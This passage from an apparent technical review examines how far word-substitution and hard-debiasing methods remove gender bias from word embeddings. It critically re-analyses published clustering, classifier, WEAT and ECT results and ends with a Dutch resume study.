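|---|---|---|
| nurse, caregiver | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| engineer, mechanic | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| nurse, engineer | 0 | 0 |

The pronouns are gone and the two groups are as far apart as ever. "Ward" and "engine" were already enough to separate them.

The cosine of zero between "nurse" and "engineer" is partly a result of discarding negative values, since vectors without negative numbers can't have a negative cosine. Karkada and colleagues use the score $2(r-1)/(r+1)$, which is close to PMI but stays finite when a pair never occurs. With it, the cosine between "nurse" and "engineer" goes from −0.70 to −0.66, and the one between "nurse" and "caregiver" goes from 0.996 to 0.997. So the result doesn't depend on discarding the negative values.

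A merged column from real text would be more informative. Words for people occur near pronouns more often than words like "gearbox" do, so the column would still help distinguish "nurse" from "gearbox".

### Where substitution does work

In a second invented text, two adjectives appear in the same kind of sentence but describe different people. Colleagues call women "bossy" and men "assertive". A third adjective, "noisy", describes engines.

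| Word | she | he | meeting | engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bossy | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| assertive | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| noisy | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Before substitution, positive PMI gives "bossy" the vector (0.59, 0, 0.41, 0) and "assertive" the vector (0, 0.59, 0.41, 0), with a cosine of 0.32. Substitution merges the pronouns into one column, where both adjectives have a value of zero, so both end up with the vector (0, 0.41, 0). Their cosine rises to 1 because the pronouns were the only difference between them.

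Real words fall between these two cases, and some evidence suggests that stereotyped occupations are nearer to the first. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) compares two quantities for words in Wikipedia: the gender lean a word should have if only its direct co-occurrences with ten gendered pairs counted, and the lean it actually had in a skip-gram embedding. Negative numbers mean female.

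| Word | Lean from direct co-occurrence | Lean in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |

"Nurse" leans female more than five times as strongly in the embedding as it would based on direct co-occurrences alone, and the lean of "architect" switches gender. Across 68 stereotyped words, the average lean, ignoring direction, rose from 0.253 to 0.450, while the average for 200 randomly chosen words stayed at about 0.12. These figures are approximate because the calculation depends on two estimated constants. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to second-order similarity, which comes from shared neighbours rather than direct co-occurrence. On this explanation, "nurse" is close to "woman" partly because both occur near a third set of words, and replacing a list of gendered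 words leaves most of that set in place.

A word can even appear more often beside the gendered word that contradicts its stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because people tend not to state what everyone assumes. Yet "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male" in their embedding.

### How gender passes into neutral words

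"Ward" has no obvious gender, so the closeness of "nurse" and "caregiver" in the worked example might seem innocent. George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, describe a route by which gender itself brings neutral words together. Suppose that writers call engineers handsome three times as often when the engineer is a man, and that two thirds of the engineers in a text are men. "Handsome" then occurs near "engineer" more often than it would if half of them were women. Equalising the sexes would reduce the co-occurrence to

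$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot3+\tfrac12\cdot1}{\tfrac23\cdot3+\tfrac13\cdot1}=\frac67$$

of its old value. Changing "he is a handsome engineer" to "they are a handsome engineer" doesn't reduce it at all. The extra association is also present in sentences that never had a pronoun, because an unspecified engineer is more likely to be a man.

George and colleagues tested this with twenty invented adjectives and twenty invented nouns, labelling half of each set feminine and half masculine. They added 32,000 sentences of the form "he is a [adjective] [noun]" or "she is a [adjective] [noun]" to three million real ones. Each adjective occurred 100 times with each noun of the same gender, 90 of them with the matching pronoun, and 60 times with each noun of the other gender, split evenly between "he" and "she". In a GloVe embedding of the text, the association between adjectives and nouns of the same gender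 had a median effect size of 1.998 on the Word Embedding Association Test, where the maximum is 2. Some of that association came through the pronouns, but if every "he" and "she" in those sentences were replaced with "they", matched pairs would still occur 100 times and mismatched pairs 60 times. That difference can only have come from gender, because the invented words have no subject matter.

Two theoretical studies suggest that a pattern shared by many words is hard to remove from the embeddings word2vec produces when it compresses the co-occurrence table into a few hundred dimensions. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) models each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not, with each attribute affecting the word's contexts independently. With $d$ attributes there are $2^d$ words,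 so the table has $4^d$ cells. Deleting every direct co-occurrence between counterparts such as "king" and "queen" changes about $2^d$ of those cells and disturbs the table by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{2^d}$, while the strength of an attribute's pattern grows like $2^d$. For $d=12$, that is about 64 against 4,096, ignoring constants, so the gender pattern is almost unchanged and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" still leads to "queen". Making the corresponding deletions in a table of real Wikipedia counts hardly reduced accuracy on such analogies.

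Karkada and colleagues found the same with the calendar. In word embeddings, the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in the right order. The researchers took a table of how often 25,000 words occur near each other in Wikipedia, deleted the counts for pairs of months, and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the rest. The months still formed a circle (they left out "May", which has other meanings). Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often near some months than others. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

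Gender probably behaves similarly, with "handsome" and "sentimental" corresponding to "ski" and "beach", although Karkada and colleagues did not test it. They deleted a few rare pairs, whereas substitution merges whole columns for some of the most frequent words in English, which word2vec fits most closely. Substitution should therefore disturb the embedding more.

### Gonen and Goldberg's argument

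The best-known case against simple debiasing concerns hard debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg argue in these steps:

1. Hard debiasing measures a word's bias by its projection on the gender direction, and removes that projection from the finished vector.
2. Removing it hardly changes how similar two neutral words are to each other.
3. Before the removal, words with the same stereotype lay close together.
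4. They therefore still do, and anyone can recover a word's old lean from its neighbours.
5. Software that uses the vectors can learn from those neighbours just as it could learn from "he" and "she".

They conclude that the method mostly hides the bias. As an example of the harm, they describe a program that screens resumes. It isn't given anyone's gender, but it learns from past decisions to favor men by using stereotyped words as cues.

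The claim about similarity follows from simple geometry. For two words of length 1, the dot product splits into a gender part and the rest:

$$w\cdot v=(w\cdot g)(v\cdot g)+w_\perp\cdot v_\perp$$

If two words have a similarity of 0.5 and each has a fairly strong gender lean of 0.3, removing the gender part subtracts $0.3\times0.3=0.09$ from the similarity, and rescaling brings the result to $0.41/0.91\approx0.45$. If each word leans by 0.08, the average for occupations in the Google News embedding, the similarity falls only to 0.497.

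Gonen and Goldberg tested whether stereotyped words still lie close together in two debiased embeddings. One was the Google News embedding after hard debiasing. The other was GN-GloVe, made with a 2018 method by Zhao and colleagues that trains GloVe vectors from scratch, pushes gender information into the last number of each vector and then discards that number. The tests excluded words on each method's list of gendered words.

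The clustering test takes the 500 most female and the 500 most male words by original projection and uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort them into two groups without gender labels. The score is the share of words that land in the group matching their original lean. The neighbour test counts how many of a word's nearest neighbours originally leaned male and correlates this count with the word's own original lean. It covers the whole vocabulary first, then professions alone. The last test is the classifier for stereotyped words.

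| Test | Google News | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

After hard debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The result also holds in Dutch, the language of the vacancies that Rus and colleagues used. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that words from three embeddings could be clustered by gender with 99.9% or 100% accuracy, both before and after hard debiasing. Accuracy for a FastText embedding was 61.1% before and 60.5% after, so strong grouping by gender is common but not universal.

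These numbers do show that some gender signal was removed. The classifier's error rate on the Google News vectors rose more than sixfold, from under 2% to 11%. The tests also use the most extreme words, so they are weak evidence about a typical word. The top of the female list includes "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", which a longer list of gendered words would have caught. The top of the male list includes "rookie" and "training_camp", and "teammates" and "knee_surgery" are also among the 500. The male cluster in news text may partly reflect sports reporting.

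### Which steps apply to retraining

Because word substitution trains new vectors, Gonen and Goldberg's argument does not transfer to it as a whole.

| Step in the argument | Hard debiasing | Word substitution |
|---|---|---|
| The method removes a gender direction | Yes | No. It changes words in the text and needs no direction |
| Neutral words keep their similarities | Yes, by geometry | No guarantee. It depends on how many contexts they share outside the list |
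| Words with the same stereotype lay together before | Yes | Yes, although shared pronouns supplied part of the closeness |
| Software can learn from the groups that remain | Yes | Yes, if groups remain |

The geometric step in the argument fails because nothing about a 300-dimensional space forces "nurse" to end up near "caregiver" again after retraining. The explanation has to come from the co-occurrence table instead. Based on that table, the two words should end up close together again if they share contexts such as "ward", and "bossy" and "assertive" should move. GN-GloVe is only a partial precedent because it trains on unaltered text, but it also trains from scratch, and a classifier was still right 96.5% of the time on its embeddings.

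A theorem by Ethayarajh and colleagues connects the two approaches. They call a word unbiased with respect to a pair such as "man" and "woman" if its cells for those two words in the co-occurrence table are equal. Under four conditions, removing the gender component from finished vectors is equivalent to training on a text in which every neutral word is unbiased. The conditions are that the vectors reproduce the table exactly, each context vector is a fixed multiple of the word vector, the vectors are not rescaled beforehand, and the removal covers every direction that the pairs span. Hard debiasing as Bolukbasi and colleagues designed it breaks the last two conditions, since it rescales vectors to length 1 and removes a single direction. Word substitution makes neutral words unbiased without needing the theorem, since "she" and "he" share one column of the table.

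The guarantee covers only the listed pairs. A word can be unbiased with respect to man–woman and still be more strongly associated with "policewoman" than with "policeman", if the difference between those two words points in a slightly different direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words by gender. A substitution list has the same limit, and a shorter list leaves out more pairs.

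The two methods can also produce different tables even when both satisfy the definition. Under the theorem's conditions, removing the gender component lowers the value in the cell for "nurse" and "receptionist" by an amount proportional to the product of their leans, while substitution doesn't change it. Substitution could therefore remove slightly less from neutral pairs than hard debiasing, unless the compressed vectors change in ways the table doesn't predict. Only tests on embeddings trained on altered text can show whether it does.

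### Gender or subject matter?

Many of these words may belong together for reasons other than gender. Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue that although "man" may be stereotypically close to both "engineer" and "car", engineers work on cars, so the association between those two words may have little to do with gender and debiasing should preserve it. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made the same point about "mathematician" and "geometry". By their measure, gender accounts for 2% of the similarity between "footballer" and "football" but 31% of the similarity between "businessman" and "football".

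This is a serious problem for the clustering test. After substitution, the worked example contains no gendered words, and only "ward" and "engine" distinguish the four occupations. A clustering algorithm would still put "nurse" with "caregiver" and "engineer" with "mechanic", with 100% accuracy. A researcher who looked only at the score would conclude that substitution had achieved nothing, even though it removed every gendered word from the example and left a correct description of who works where.

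A low score can be a bad sign, because a method that scattered all words at random would score 50%, the score for random grouping, and be useless. Researchers still often treat 50% as the goal. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* does so explicitly, and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) counts a result near it as almost perfect. In the latter's comparison of methods, the neighbours of "nurse" in the original vectors included "seamstress" and "schoolteacher", which share little with nursing except that women traditionally did the work. With the paper's method, they included "clinic", "hospital" and "patient", which any useful embedding should keep near "nurse". One rival method moved "nurse" away from both kinds of related word.

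George and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how dispersed stereotyped words ought to be, because a word's stereotype is partly predictable from its ordinary meaning. They prefer to test particular stereotypes that subject matter doesn't easily explain, such as whether adjectives like "handsome" and "boastful" lie closer to male-dominated professions than "sentimental" and "fussy" do. The masculine adjectives do lie closer in ordinary GloVe vectors, with a median effect size of 1.14 over ten training runs (range 0.93 to 1.26). This test reduces the problem of ordinary meaning but doesn't remove it, because "strong" and "tough" are also on the masculine list and some male-dominated jobs do require strength.

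For the older tests, the change in a score is more informative than its distance from 50%. A fall from 99.9% to 92.5% shows that the method removed something, but the remaining 92.5% reflects an unknown mix of stereotype and subject matter. Even the fall is hard to interpret if the method also damaged ordinary meanings.

The objection is strong against anyone who reads a clustering score as a measure of prejudice. It matters little to an employer who wants to keep software from inferring an applicant's gender, because the word "ward" is a proxy for gender whether it reflects a stereotype or the applicant's actual job. The employer could remove that signal only by hiding that the applicant is a nurse.

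## How embeddings trained on substituted text score on bias tests

The co-occurrence table suggests that substitution should move words such as "bossy" and "assertive" but leave "nurse" near "caregiver". Bartl and Leavy trained embeddings on text in which neutral words replaced gendered ones, and Hargrave, in a 2022 thesis at Queen Mary University of London, used joint tokens instead. In both experiments, a gender classifier could still sort stereotyped words with 96% to 99% accuracy. The other results are harder to interpret, partly because several tests rely on "he" and "she", which substitution removes.

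### Neutral rewriting and the association test

Bartl and Leavy took half of their text from web pages, 30% from news and 20% from Wikipedia. They used the NeuTral Rewriter to change gendered pronouns to forms of "they" and 91 gendered nouns to neutral ones. They then used CBOW to train one word2vec embedding on the original text and another on the rewritten text, and made a third by hard-debiasing the first.

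The usual word lists for the Word Embedding Association Test include "he", "she", "his" and "her", which have no vectors in the second embedding. Bartl and Leavy used only nouns and adjectives that the rewriter does not change, such as "father", "man" and "male". They ran five tests of gender associations and four of other associations, such as whether flowers are closer than insects to pleasant words.

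| Test | $S$, original | $S$, rewritten | $S$, hard-debiased | $d$, original | $d$, rewritten | $d$, hard-debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.28 | 1.06 | 0 | 1.95 | 1.92 | 1.69 |
| Maths and arts | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0 | 1.37 | 1.51 | 1.42 |
| Science and arts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.86 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| Male- and female-dominated professions | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 0.42 |
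| Computer science and childcare | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.87 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| Flowers and insects | 1.95 | 1.82 | 2.03 | 1.51 | 1.44 | 1.52 |
| Instruments and weapons | 2.97 | 2.81 | 2.98 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Disease and health | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.48 |
| Young and old people's names | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The raw statistic $S$ fell in all five gender tests after rewriting, and Bartl and Leavy conclude that neutral language reduces stereotyping. The effect size $d$ doesn't support such a general conclusion. It rose for maths and arts and for science and arts, hardly changed for names and professions, and fell clearly only for computer science and childcare.

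The last four tests show roughly how much $S$ changes for reasons unrelated to gender stereotypes. The changes ranged from −8% to +9%, including a 7% fall for flowers and insects. The 5% fall for science and arts is within that range, and the 12% fall for maths and arts is only a little outside it. The falls for professions (22%), names (17%) and computer science (15%) are more convincing. But Bartl and Leavy trained only one embedding on each text, and training starts from random vectors, so some of these differences could be chance.

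The professions test is also harder to interpret because its list of male-dominated jobs includes "firefighter", "officer" and "supervisor", which the rewriter uses to replace "fireman", "policeman" (as "police officer") and "foreman". After rewriting, the vector for "firefighter" also reflects every sentence that used to say "fireman". These changes in usage could have raised or lowered the score.

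### Why the statistic fell and the effect size rose

With $n$ words in each set, the gap between the two sets' average associations is $S/n$, and the standard deviation over all the words is

$$\sigma=\frac{S}{n\,d}$$

For maths and arts, with eight words in each set, the gap fell from 0.033 to 0.029, or 12%, while the standard deviation fell from 0.024 to 0.019, or about 20%. Because the words within each set became more alike in their gender associations by a larger proportion than the gap shrank, the test separates maths words from arts words more cleanly than it did before rewriting.

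$S$ can also fall when no maths or arts word has moved at all. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, rewrite a word's association as

$$s(w,A,B)=\cos(w,\hat a-\hat b)\;\lVert\hat a-\hat b\rVert$$

where $\hat a$ is the average of the male words' vectors, each scaled to length 1, and $\hat b$ is the same for the female words. The largest possible association is therefore $\lVert\hat a-\hat b\rVert$, the distance between the two averages. This distance differs from one embedding to another, so the raw associations are not on a common scale.

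Rewriting probably shortens the distance between the averages. In ordinary text, "father" often occurs near "he" and "mother" near "she", but in the rewritten text both occur near "they". If, for example, the distance fell from 0.50 to 0.44 and every maths and arts word kept its angle to the line between the averages, all the associations would shrink by 12%. $S$ would fall from 0.26 to 0.23, the change that Bartl and Leavy found, but the effect size $d$ would stay the same. Bartl and Leavy didn't report the distance, so we can't tell how much of the fall in $S$ came from it. It can't be the only cause, because $d$ rose.

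Debiasing is meant to produce smaller differences, and these are a real but limited reduction in direct bias. If "father" and "mother" have become more alike, "algebra" is closer to equidistant from them, whichever word moved. This doesn't mean that "algebra" and "poetry" now occur in less gendered contexts, and a program can learn to treat maths words differently from arts words as easily as before.

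Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that with one word in each set, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. In their example, "dog" and "cat" get the maximum effect size with "womanly" and "manly" as the attributes, although $S$ is only 0.001. They also show that the choice of attribute words can reverse the result. "Door" scores as more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman".

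The same weakness affects the hard-debiased results. For maths and arts, $S$ is close to zero because hard debiasing makes neutral words equidistant from pairs such as "man" and "woman". Yet $d$ is 1.42, higher than in the original embedding, because $d$ is a ratio of two very small numbers. Bartl and Leavy also mark the near-zero result as statistically significant, which can happen because the significance test doesn't depend on the size of the associations either.

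The zero for names and careers is harder to believe and may be an error. If $S$ is below 0.005 and $d$ is 1.69, the standard deviation across the sixteen names must have fallen from about 0.08 to less than 0.0004. Removing one direction from the vectors shouldn't make names that similar, and Gonen and Goldberg still found a strong association between names and career or family words after hard debiasing.

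Effect sizes also moved in both directions when Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word2vec on text plus a copy with its gendered words swapped. For arts and sciences, $d$ rose from 1.51 to 1.66 on Wikipedia but fell from 1.50 to 1.05 on news text. *The SAME score* (2022) argues that a high effect size is good evidence of bias but a low one is weak evidence that bias is absent, so the test is not enough to evaluate a debiasing method. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) recounts that the test was designed to show that embeddings reproduce human associations, and that researchers only later used it to predict bias.

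Bartl and Leavy therefore claim more than their results support. Rewriting the text made neutral words' distances from male and female nouns more equal, most clearly for professions, names and computing. The evidence that it reduced the stereotype for maths, science and the arts is weak.

### The Embedding Coherence Test

The Embedding Coherence Test (ECT) compares rankings, which avoids the problem of scale. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, average the vectors of a set of male words and do the same for a set of female words. They then rank professions by how close they are to each average and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

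$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of professions and $\delta_i$ is the difference between profession $i$'s two ranks. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, which is the goal.

Suppose the professions closest to the female average are, in order, nurse, teacher, doctor and engineer, while the male order is doctor, nurse, teacher and engineer. The rank differences are 1, 1, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 6, so the score is $\rho=1-36/60=0.4$. Because the test uses only the order, it can't detect a bias that affects every profession equally. If the female and male orders matched, the score would be 1 even if all four professions were much closer to the male average.

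| Words ranked | Original | Rewritten | Hard-debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and science | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Male- and female-dominated professions | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Computer science and childcare | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Only the professions score improved after rewriting. Bartl and Leavy say the arts and science score also increased, but by their figures it fell by 0.01. Even the improvement for professions is fragile because the list has only 25 words. If one profession's two ranks went from 15 places apart to equal, the score would rise by almost 0.09, which is the whole observed change. Hard debiasing did much better here, as expected from its equalising step.

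Dev and Phillips had already tried the test on altered text. Using a list of 75 word pairs, they randomly replaced listed words in Wikipedia with their partners half the time, then trained GloVe on the result. The score for gendered word pairs rose from 0.798 to 0.983. Random flipping gives "he" and "she" nearly the same contexts, so it was almost inevitable that their rankings would agree. With first names in place of gendered words, the score fell from 0.832 to 0.714. Dev and Phillips didn't expect an improvement there because flipping doesn't change names.

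Another of their results makes the fall for names hard to interpret. When they flipped every listed word, the score for names fell further, to 0.587, and the score on a general test of word similarity fell from 0.637 to 0.536. But if the 75 pairs are strictly one-to-one, flipping every word only swaps the labels within each pair. GloVe then trains on otherwise identical data, and names and professions should keep their positions. Either the pairs were not one-to-one, or something else differed between the runs.

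### Clusters and classifiers after rewriting

Bartl and Leavy also ran the clustering and classifier tests, using the 1,000 most gendered words of the original embedding for both.

| Test | Original | Rewritten | Hard-debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Classifier accuracy | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Rewriting lowered both scores by two points. For the hard-debiased classifier, the paper's text gives 98%, but its table gives 1.0. The researchers see the lower scores as an advantage over hard debiasing, which made the words easier to cluster, and infer that gender is encoded in a more complex way than a single direction can capture. The inference is probably correct, but the table is weak evidence for it.

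The original embedding's clustering score here, 66%, is unusually low. It is not far above the 50% of random grouping, whereas Gonen and Goldberg's original embedding scored 99.9%. Hard debiasing lowered the score in their test but raised it by 27 points here, which is hard to explain if debiasing removes gender from the vectors.

Differences in vector length may explain this result. The k-means algorithm groups points by distance, so it can separate a long vector from a short one even if they point the same way. Hard debiasing scales every vector to length 1, but Bartl and Leavy don't report whether they did the same for the other two embeddings. If they didn't, k-means may have split the original words partly by length, and the hard-debiased words mostly by direction, which reflects gender. In that case the 0.93 is not comparable with the other two scores, and the apparent advantage of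 rewriting could disappear. Clustering all three embeddings again with vectors of equal length would show whether it does.

The comparison between embeddings from the original and rewritten text doesn't have this problem, because both were trained with the same program. It suggests that rewriting removed very little of the information that a classifier uses.

Rewriting the text changed the embedding's scores on two standard benchmarks, SimLex-999 and WordSim-353, by at most 0.01. These scores are correlations between cosine similarities and people's ratings of word pairs. An engineer who wants neutral pronouns for other reasons can therefore use them with almost no loss of quality, at least for English text of this kind.

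### Joint tokens and an added gender dimension

Hargrave removed more gendered words and then put gender back in a controlled way. The text came from three Wikipedia samples of about 500 million tokens each (A, B and C) and two combinations of them (A+B and A+C). Hargrave replaced the words in each of 77 gender pairs with a joint token, and replaced 7,082 first names with a single token. Those names account for over 95% of the first names given in the United States since 1880.

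Hargrave trained GloVe on the original and altered texts. GloVe fits word vectors so that their dot products, plus an adjustment for each word, approximate the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts. On the altered text, it learned 199 numbers for each word. Hargrave then added a 200th number for gender: 0.1 for the male word of a pair, −0.1 for the female word and 0 for all words outside the lists. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, introduced GN-GloVe, which instead learns the gender number during training.

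A first name gets 0.1 multiplied by

$$q=\frac{\text{boys}-\text{girls}}{\text{boys}+\text{girls}}$$

which is 1 for a name given only to boys and −1 for one given only to girls. In 2020, 456 boys and 1,729 girls were named Taylor. On those counts alone $q$ is −0.58, so Taylor's gender number would be −0.058. Hargrave used the totals for all years.

This arrangement guarantees that direct bias is zero. If $u$ stands for the 199 learned numbers of he_she and $x$ for those of a neutral word $w$, then

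$$v_{\text{he}}=(u,\,0.1),\qquad v_{\text{she}}=(u,\,-0.1),\qquad v_w=(x,\,0)$$

$$v_w\cdot(v_{\text{he}}-v_{\text{she}})=x\cdot 0+0\times0.2=0$$

The result doesn't depend on $x$, so it would be the same for any text, even if GloVe had learned nothing. Rescaling the vectors doesn't change the result either, because "he" and "she" have equal lengths. The embedding passed all four tests of direct bias that Hargrave ran on every sample, which confirms that the arithmetic is right but provides no evidence about what GloVe learned from the altered text.

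The same rule applies to gendered words that are missing from the lists. Hargrave left out pairs of animal words, for example, so their gender number is also 0. Of the 7,082 names, 516 are also ordinary words that appear in an English dictionary. "Art" is one of them, so the embedding lost the word's usual meaning, and Hargrave had to use "theatre" or "painting" instead in tests about the arts.

### Ships and the clustering score

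The tests of indirect bias use only the vectors learned for neutral words, so their results are not fixed in advance. In the original embeddings, both clustering and the classifier were 100% accurate. The table gives their accuracy for embeddings trained on the altered text, along with the neighbour correlations for all words and for professions.

| Sample | Clustering | Classifier | Neighbours, all words (before → after) | Neighbours, professions (before → after) |
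|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.695 | 0.986 | 0.729 → 0.680 | 0.817 → 0.788 |
| B | 0.988 | 0.979 | 0.707 → 0.658 | 0.783 → 0.753 |
| C | 0.727 | 0.979 | 0.714 → 0.664 | 0.794 → 0.745 |
| A+B | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.711 → 0.679 | 0.796 → 0.766 |
| A+C | 0.705 | 0.988 | 0.703 → 0.672 | 0.766 → 0.720 |

The classifier results and the neighbour correlations changed little. Clustering accuracy fell to about 70% on three samples, which would be a much better result than hard debiasing's, but it hardly fell on the other two.

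Hargrave looked at the words in the three samples with low scores and found the likely reason. The words that originally leaned most female included "destroyer", "funnels", "sank", "torpedoed" and "drydock". English writers often call a ship "she", so words about ships had picked up a female lean. Once he_she replaced the pronoun, nothing connected "torpedoed" with women. K-means was set to make exactly two groups, so it put the naval words in one and all the other words, male-leaning and female-leaning, in the other.

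A little arithmetic shows how far this goes towards explaining the scores. Suppose that $N$ of the 500 female words are about ships. The naval group then contains $N$ female words, and the other group contains 500 male words and $500-N$ female ones. The accuracy is

$$\frac{N+500}{1000}$$

Accuracies of 0.695 and 0.727 correspond to 195 and 227 naval words. If there were that many, they alone could explain the low scores, and the remaining female words might be as easy to tell from the male ones as before. Running k-means with three clusters instead of two would test this. On samples B and A+B, where the ship words did not split off, clustering was still about 99% accurate.

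Substitution nevertheless succeeded with the ship example, because it removed the female association of "torpedoed". That association came only from a pronoun, much as "bossy" and "assertive" differed only in their pronouns in the invented example. It has little to do with stereotypes about women, though. The ship example also shows a weakness of the classifier test. A classifier trained on some naval words labelled "female" can learn to label every naval word "female", and the test will count this as recovering gender.

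Cluster centres moved closer together on all five samples, by up to 20%, so the clusters partly merged. Hargrave suggests that GloVe limits the effect. It takes the logarithm of each count and gives no extra weight to counts above 100, which limits how closely even a very frequent token such as he_she can pull words together. The text also still contains words such as "pregnant" and the names of sex-specific cancers, which have no exact opposite to pair with.

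GloVe's weighting can't be the whole explanation, because word2vec fits frequent pairs more closely and the classifier in Bartl and Leavy's experiment also lost only two points. Hargrave's longer list, which included first names and everyday words such as "father" and "woman", did no better on the classifier test. The experiments used different texts and methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a longer list of gendered words has a limited effect on indirect bias.

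### A score that depends on the order of the words

Hargrave also repeated a version of the clustering test by Hall Maudslay and colleagues. The test first uses t-SNE, a method meant to keep neighbouring vectors together, to plot the vectors as points on a flat map. K-means then groups the points, and the V-measure scores how well the groups match the original genders, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). Hargrave ran the test again with the words in a different order, and once more without t-SNE.

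| Sample | Original text | Altered text | Altered text, other word order | Altered text, no t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.963 | 0.262 | 0.786 | 0.827 |
| B | 0.928 | 0.567 | 0.283 | 0.827 |
| C | 0.940 | 0.354 | 0.568 | 0.299 |
| A+B | 0.955 | 0.446 | 0.719 | 0.871 |
| A+C | 0.903 | 0.683 | 0.714 | 0.829 |

On sample A, substitution appears highly effective in one order and modestly effective in the other, although the vectors are identical. Without t-SNE, the four scores are more consistent, between 0.827 and 0.871, and suggest a much smaller effect. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used t-SNE to get a V-measure of 0.609 on Wikipedia after swapping names as well as gendered words, so that result may also depend on the order.

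A test of whether male and female names are closer to career or family words is even less informative. Hargrave got a p-value of 0.524 on all five samples, which looks like proof that the association is gone. The vectors explain why the result is always the same. All names share the same learned numbers $u$, so the cosine between a name and a neutral word is

$$\frac{x\cdot u}{\lVert x\rVert\sqrt{\lVert u\rVert^2+0.01\,q^2}}$$

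A name affects the test only through $q^2$, which is the same for an entirely male name and an entirely female one, so the test measures how one-sided the names are but not which gender they belong to. The differences are smaller than one in a million, and replacing "Joan" with "Karen" changes the p-value from 0.524 to 0.039. Averaging over 500 random selections of names gave a p-value of 0.352 on sample A. Hargrave takes this as a sign that the bias has gone, but the method would give names this property whatever the text contained.

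### Measuring gender without "he" and "she"

Neutral replacement leaves no she–he direction to project words onto. Hargrave's embedding has one, but it encodes only the number Hargrave assigned, so a projection of zero for "nurse" means that "nurse" wasn't on the list.

Because Bartl and Leavy used nouns, their three embeddings can be compared with one another but not with those in studies that used pronouns. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, measured the gender lean of 320 professions with ten different word pairs. On one measure, "surgeon" leaned male with she–he and female with woman–man. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way with all ten pairs on the projection measures. On another measure, "surgeon" leaned male with she–he, while the plural "surgeons" leaned female with the same pair.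 *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) describes an earlier comparison of 178 gender pairs that also found large effects.

The vectors for gendered nouns that were not replaced also change during retraining, because the pronouns that used to surround those nouns are gone. If "nurse" has a smaller projection on woman–man afterwards, either "nurse" or the direction may have changed. First names could define another direction if the substitution leaves them in place. Dev and Phillips found that, in ordinary embeddings, a direction based on ten common names of each gender had a cosine of 0.809 with one based on gendered words. But names also carry information about age and ethnicity, and their vectors change too when the pronouns around them are removed.

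The clustering and classifier tests avoid the problem by taking each word's gender lean from the original embedding, then checking whether the new vectors still reveal it. This favors the original embedding, since the labels come from its own vectors, including any chance effects of training. A second embedding trained on the same unaltered text might also score slightly below 100%. Neither experiment included this control, so some of the one- or two-point fall in classifier accuracy may come from retraining alone.

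Documents by people of known gender make a better test. A researcher can train one classifier on document vectors from the original embedding and another on vectors from the embedding trained on substituted text, then compare how accurately each predicts the writer's gender. The gender labels come from outside both embeddings, and the test doesn't require a vector for "he" or "she".

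## Predicting gender from resumes after substitution

In 2022, Rus and colleagues compared document vectors in this way on 904,576 Dutch resumes, using first names to label each writer's gender. Word substitution lowered the gender classifier's AUC only from 0.94 to 0.93, while a neural network trained to hide gender lowered it to 0.82. They also tested how well each set of vectors predicted people's industries, and whether women and men got recommendations for equally well-paid jobs.

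### The data and the three versions

The resumes and vacancies came from DPG Recruitment, part of a media company in Amsterdam. Each job seeker had chosen one or more of 21 industry groups. Rus and colleagues dropped 65% of the resumes because of missing data and another 3% because the first name was ambiguous. That left 437,403 women and 467,173 men. The anonymised texts contained no dates or company names, so the classifier couldn't use gaps between jobs or well-known employers as clues.

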